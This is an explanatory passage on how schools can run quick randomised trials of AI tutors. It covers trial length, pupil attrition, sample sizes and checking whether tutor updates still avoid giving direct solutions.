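Trials don't have to take years. The Sierra Leone trial took nine weeks, and its results appeared about five months later. The researchers deliberately let Google replace the model two-thirds of the way through, as would happen in an ordinary classroom. The result therefore applies to a product that changes, but it can't show which model helped more.

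Schools can run even quicker trials themselves. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), practitioners randomly assigned pupils preparing for GCSE science exams to an AI tutor called Medly or to their usual revision. Medly's users scored 13.95 marks on average and the others 11.39, a gain of 0.33 standard deviations. But 31% of the 929 pupils who took the first test missed the second, and more of them were from the comparison group than from the Medly group. If the pupils who left the comparison group were stronger than those who stayed, the result exaggerates the benefit, so schools running quick trials need to follow up pupils who miss a test.

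One school usually has too few pupils to reliably detect a loss as large as the one from the plain chatbot in Turkey. A trial needs about 435 pupils in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a loss that large. A pre-test that explains half the variation in scores would cut this to about 220. Ten schools could fill both groups if each enrolled 44 pupils and assigned them individually within the school.

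A school can check some updates to a tutor without running a new trial. If the tutor helps because it makes pupils think before it shows them a solution, the school can test whether each new version still does so. It could run the same 100 requests for answers through each version in an afternoon. In the Sierra Leone trial, a second Gemini model classified 2.1% of the Gemini tutor's messages as direct solutions. If that share rose to 20% after an update, the trial's result would no longer be a reason to trust the tutor.

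A two-month trial is too short to measure how relying on an AI tutor for several years affects a pupil. A school can begin to find out by keeping some classes without the tutor for a full year and giving every class the same exam at the end, taken without the tutor.
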